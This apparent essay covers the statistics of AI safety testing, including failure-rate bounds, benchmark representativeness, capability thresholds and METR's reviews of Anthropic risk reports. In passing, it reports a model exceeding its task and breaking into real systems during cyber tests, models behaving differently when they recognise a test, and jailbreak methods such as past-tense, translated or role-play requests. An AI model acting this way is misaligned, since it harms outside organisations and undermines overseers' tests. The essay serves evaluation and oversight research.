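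A test with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be zero, but the limit falls slowly as trials are added. If the retailer's customer-service agent made no serious errors in 4,000 requests, its error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300. To lower the limit to one failure a day at a million uses a day, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

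### Freezing the plan does not lower the bound

The formula depends only on the number of trials and the number of failures, so registering a plan does not change the 1% upper bound. Registration protects the 95% confidence level by making it harder to run many batches and publish only one with no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing a single batch of 300 trials without a failure, but a 63% chance of doing so at least once in twenty batches.

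### Trials that differ from real use

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring from a safety test that a model will be safe in real use. The test must include enough trials, its inputs must represent real use, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond those inputs.

Evaluators often have fewer independent trials than they think, because they tend to write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will usually refuse the others. This correlation shrinks the effective sample, as it does with related forecasting questions. Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates, with 25 variations each. If answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts are equivalent to only 300 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or about 88, independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If the model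 treated all variations of a template alike, the evaluator would have only 12 independent trials and a ceiling of 22%.

What evaluators count also matters. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can therefore estimate the share of risky prompts, at between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not the share of harmful responses, even though responses are what users receive.

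A mismatch between the test and real use can be more serious, because running more trials does not reduce it. Suppose all 300 prompts are in English, but 5% of real requests are in languages in which the system fails one time in five. At a million requests a day, the system would fail 10,000 times a day in those languages, and an English-only test would miss these failures even with a million prompts.

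Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary users, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

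The last condition fails when a model has learned to refuse certain wordings. Attackers have got models to answer requests they normally refuse by putting the requests in the past tense, translating them, encoding them or presenting them as role play. Kaur therefore wants developers to report how a model performs against kinds of attack that were not in the original test.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

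Kaur disagrees with some critics' conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and calculates how informative a clean result is at different failure rates. The table shows this for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, assuming the prompts are independent.

| True failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses | Chance that 520 prompts show no failure | Trials needed to cut that chance below 5% |
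|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Existing tests are therefore large enough to assess common failures but far too small to assess rare ones, including most of the catastrophes that regulators worry about.

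Suppose a regulator thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the system then passes all 520 prompts in a test, the lower rate becomes about 14 times as likely as the higher one, and the regulator should be about 93% confident in it. One failure in 520 would still favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, passing all 520 prompts raises the regulator's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 56%.

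A regulator can use this reasoning to set the size of a test before anyone runs it. Suppose releasing an unsafe system would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the two failure rates seem equally likely before the test. A test with no failures then justifies release only if that result is at least 100 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. This takes 915 trials when the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

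Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical limit. With that many, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the failure rate being tested for is below about 1 in 72,000. The limit is an assumption, and running prompts keeps getting cheaper, but writing 100,000 prompts that differ in ways that matter is much harder than running them.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a red team's campaign finds the fault in 90% of the systems that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of acceptable systems. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is acceptable improve by a factor of nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign wrongly reports the fault in 85% of acceptable systems, finding nothing improves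 the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

These rates are invented, and evaluators rarely know the real ones. To measure the first, they have to check how often the red team finds the fault in a model known to have it. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. Evaluators also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, even if the attacker tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

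Kaur recommends four reforms:

- Developers register the harms they will test for, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule before they decide on a release.
- They state which claim a result supports. "No harmful outputs in 520 prompts" would become "a failure rate of at most 1 in 174".
- Independent bodies keep some test questions secret.
- Independent evaluators judge whether the test was capable of supporting the claim.

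The second reform would take developers almost no effort, since they already have the figures. Yet in nine published safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### Rare failures in practice

A small test can be very informative when it finds a failure. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate is about 11% to 35%. If none of the 43 runs had gone wrong, the rate could still have been as high as 6.7%.

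The rate applies only to the conditions of the test, in which the institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. A business cannot use it to estimate how often the model will misbehave while answering email. But the nine runs prove that the model can behave this way, however many other runs are clean.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns much rarer failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases, or about 1 in 47,000, where the model had broken into real systems. An evaluator who picked 300 of those transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the three.

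Anthropic later found a fourth case in transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the reassuringly low rate of four in 481 million is meaningless. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told the model it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration left the model connected to the internet, so the failures occurred in a situation that nobody had intended to test.

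### The assumptions behind a safety test

Evaluators cannot calculate the chance that they have overlooked a danger. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions their safety tests depend on, and they describe three such assumptions for existing models.

The evaluators must first have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible for misuse by people, if the evaluators know as much as the likely attackers. Anticipating the harm a model could cause by acting on its own is much harder, because the model may find options that no person has considered.

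The test tasks must also reflect the real danger. Evaluators cannot test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon by having them build one, so they use a substitute, or proxy, such as questions about solving problems in a laboratory. If the model fails the proxy, they conclude that it could not help with the weapon. This conclusion holds only if any model that could help with the weapon would also pass the proxy. A model that could help in a way the proxy doesn't test might fail it and be wrongly judged safe.

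Finally, the evaluators must have brought out the best the model can do. A model may fail because they gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and an attacker may get better results from it. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which METR (2026) raised as a weakness in the alignment evidence for Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers who want to stop before they build a dangerous model have to make further assumptions. They look for precursor abilities, or warning signs, in today's models. This works only if the warning signs always come before the danger and the gap is long enough for someone to notice and act. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that no method existed for predicting how long that gap would be, or even whether there would be one.

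They want regulators to halt development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions, even when the tests show no sign of danger. They say many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would stop work on the most advanced models. Even people who think the danger is remote, and will find that unreasonable, could ask a developer to list its assumptions in the registered plan, along with the evidence that would lead it to abandon each one. Critics could then challenge the choice of proxy before the results came in.

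A proxy test can show that a model lacks an ability only while there are tasks that the model reliably fails, so it can quickly stop being useful. Before Mythos 5's release in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish the limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

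### Thresholds with a promised response

Developers use capability thresholds to connect such tests to decisions. A threshold works like the retailer's pass mark, except that crossing it requires the developer to add safeguards or stop. The best-known thresholds are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | What is fixed | Promised response | Who decides | How the text can change |
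|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3, 2026) | Thresholds for automating AI research and for chemical and biological weapons | Regular reports arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable | The company | The company amends it and lists the changes in its next Risk Report |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The company revises it, and may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards |
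| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical capability levels, with early-warning tests for them | A written safety case before public release, and before some large internal uses | Internal governance bodies | The company revises it |

All three companies set their own thresholds, judge whether their own models have crossed them, and can rewrite them. The thresholds also leave room for judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model meets that standard. One version of the "Critical" level is easier to check. It requires several months in which a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

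The promised response can also be weaker than it looks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. The change may be sensible for a company whose rivals have not promised to stop, but outsiders who relied on the old promise no longer know what Anthropic will do when it crosses a threshold.

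The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to state when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. The companies' thresholds include no such estimate. Developers may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They must also record how and why they change their frameworks, with a version number and date, much like a deviation log.

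A regulator could score those estimates. A developer that gives a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by the end of 2027 gets a Brier score of 0.64 if it gets there by then, and a run of such scores would show that it notices danger too late. But a developer that answers "between 2027 and 2035" commits to very little. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary, so the public may never see the forecasts.

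### How OpenAI's persuasion threshold disappeared

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category for persuasion. A model would reach "High" if its arguments were as effective as those of someone able to change opinion across a country. In late 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating, then "Medium", by the end of 2025. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so AI Digest had to void the question.

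OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also wanted the framework to focus on risks that were measurable and either sudden or irreversible. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

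Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the magazine Fortune that this change was a mistake, because language models were becoming more persuasive. The change also moved much of the checking from before a model's release to afterwards, when people might already have been misled. Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

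OpenAI had good reason to be unhappy with the old threshold. There is no agreed test for being as persuasive as a national leader, and evaluators can reach whatever verdict they like when nobody can measure the criterion. Having been written first is not enough reason to keep a bad threshold. The objection applies more strongly to how OpenAI changed it. The company could have replaced the definition with one it could test, or judged its next model under both the old and new rules and published both verdicts, so that readers would know whether the change affected the result.

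Voided questions can also distort the record of forecasts. If companies tend to drop a category just before their models reach the threshold, the voided questions would have resolved "yes", and people who expected danger look more pessimistic than they were. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion for this reason. AI Digest could have kept the question from being voided by naming a fallback at the start, such as three outside judges who would apply the 2024 definition if OpenAI stopped doing so.

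### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most detailed attempt by a developer to assess catastrophic risk. METR has reviewed several and repeatedly accepted the conclusion while criticising the evidence for it.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Fixing a rule for missing answers beforehand would have prevented that mistake. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated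 a key field.

By the next report, in August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning its models did too well for the tests to be informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the company still rated this risk as low but was less sure of it. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. It also had to revise an earlier judgement about known chemical and biological weapons after finding that one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had had a gap for eleven months.

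In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

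Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A red team that has never been tried on a faulty model raises the same doubt. If a company would probably have rated the risk "low" even if it had been higher, the rating is weak evidence, however carefully the company followed its procedure. A judgement that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited has to be made again for every more capable model.

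The review was based only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the much wider access that Anthropic has since given METR.

METR saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In September, Cotra had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing was premature, because there are no established methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Cotra also argued that companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

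### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones.

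METR had published its own findings five days earlier. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could read much of the same evidence and still disagree about whether a warning was due in July, even though the threshold had been fixed in advance.

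One good reason to let expectations trigger a threshold is that a company that waits for proof may have no time left to act if the gap between the warning signs and the danger is short, as Barnett and Thiergart feared. But expectations give outsiders nothing to check. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports no such expectation has looked hard enough, and a company selling shares may have commercial reasons to describe its progress as fast.

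Anthropic could make the judgement testable by publishing the forecast behind it. For example, it could give an 80% chance that by the end of June 2027 its models will be improving three times as fast as in the earlier period, on a measure that METR has fixed and will score. Anthropic could act on the forecast now, and everyone else could judge its accuracy next summer.
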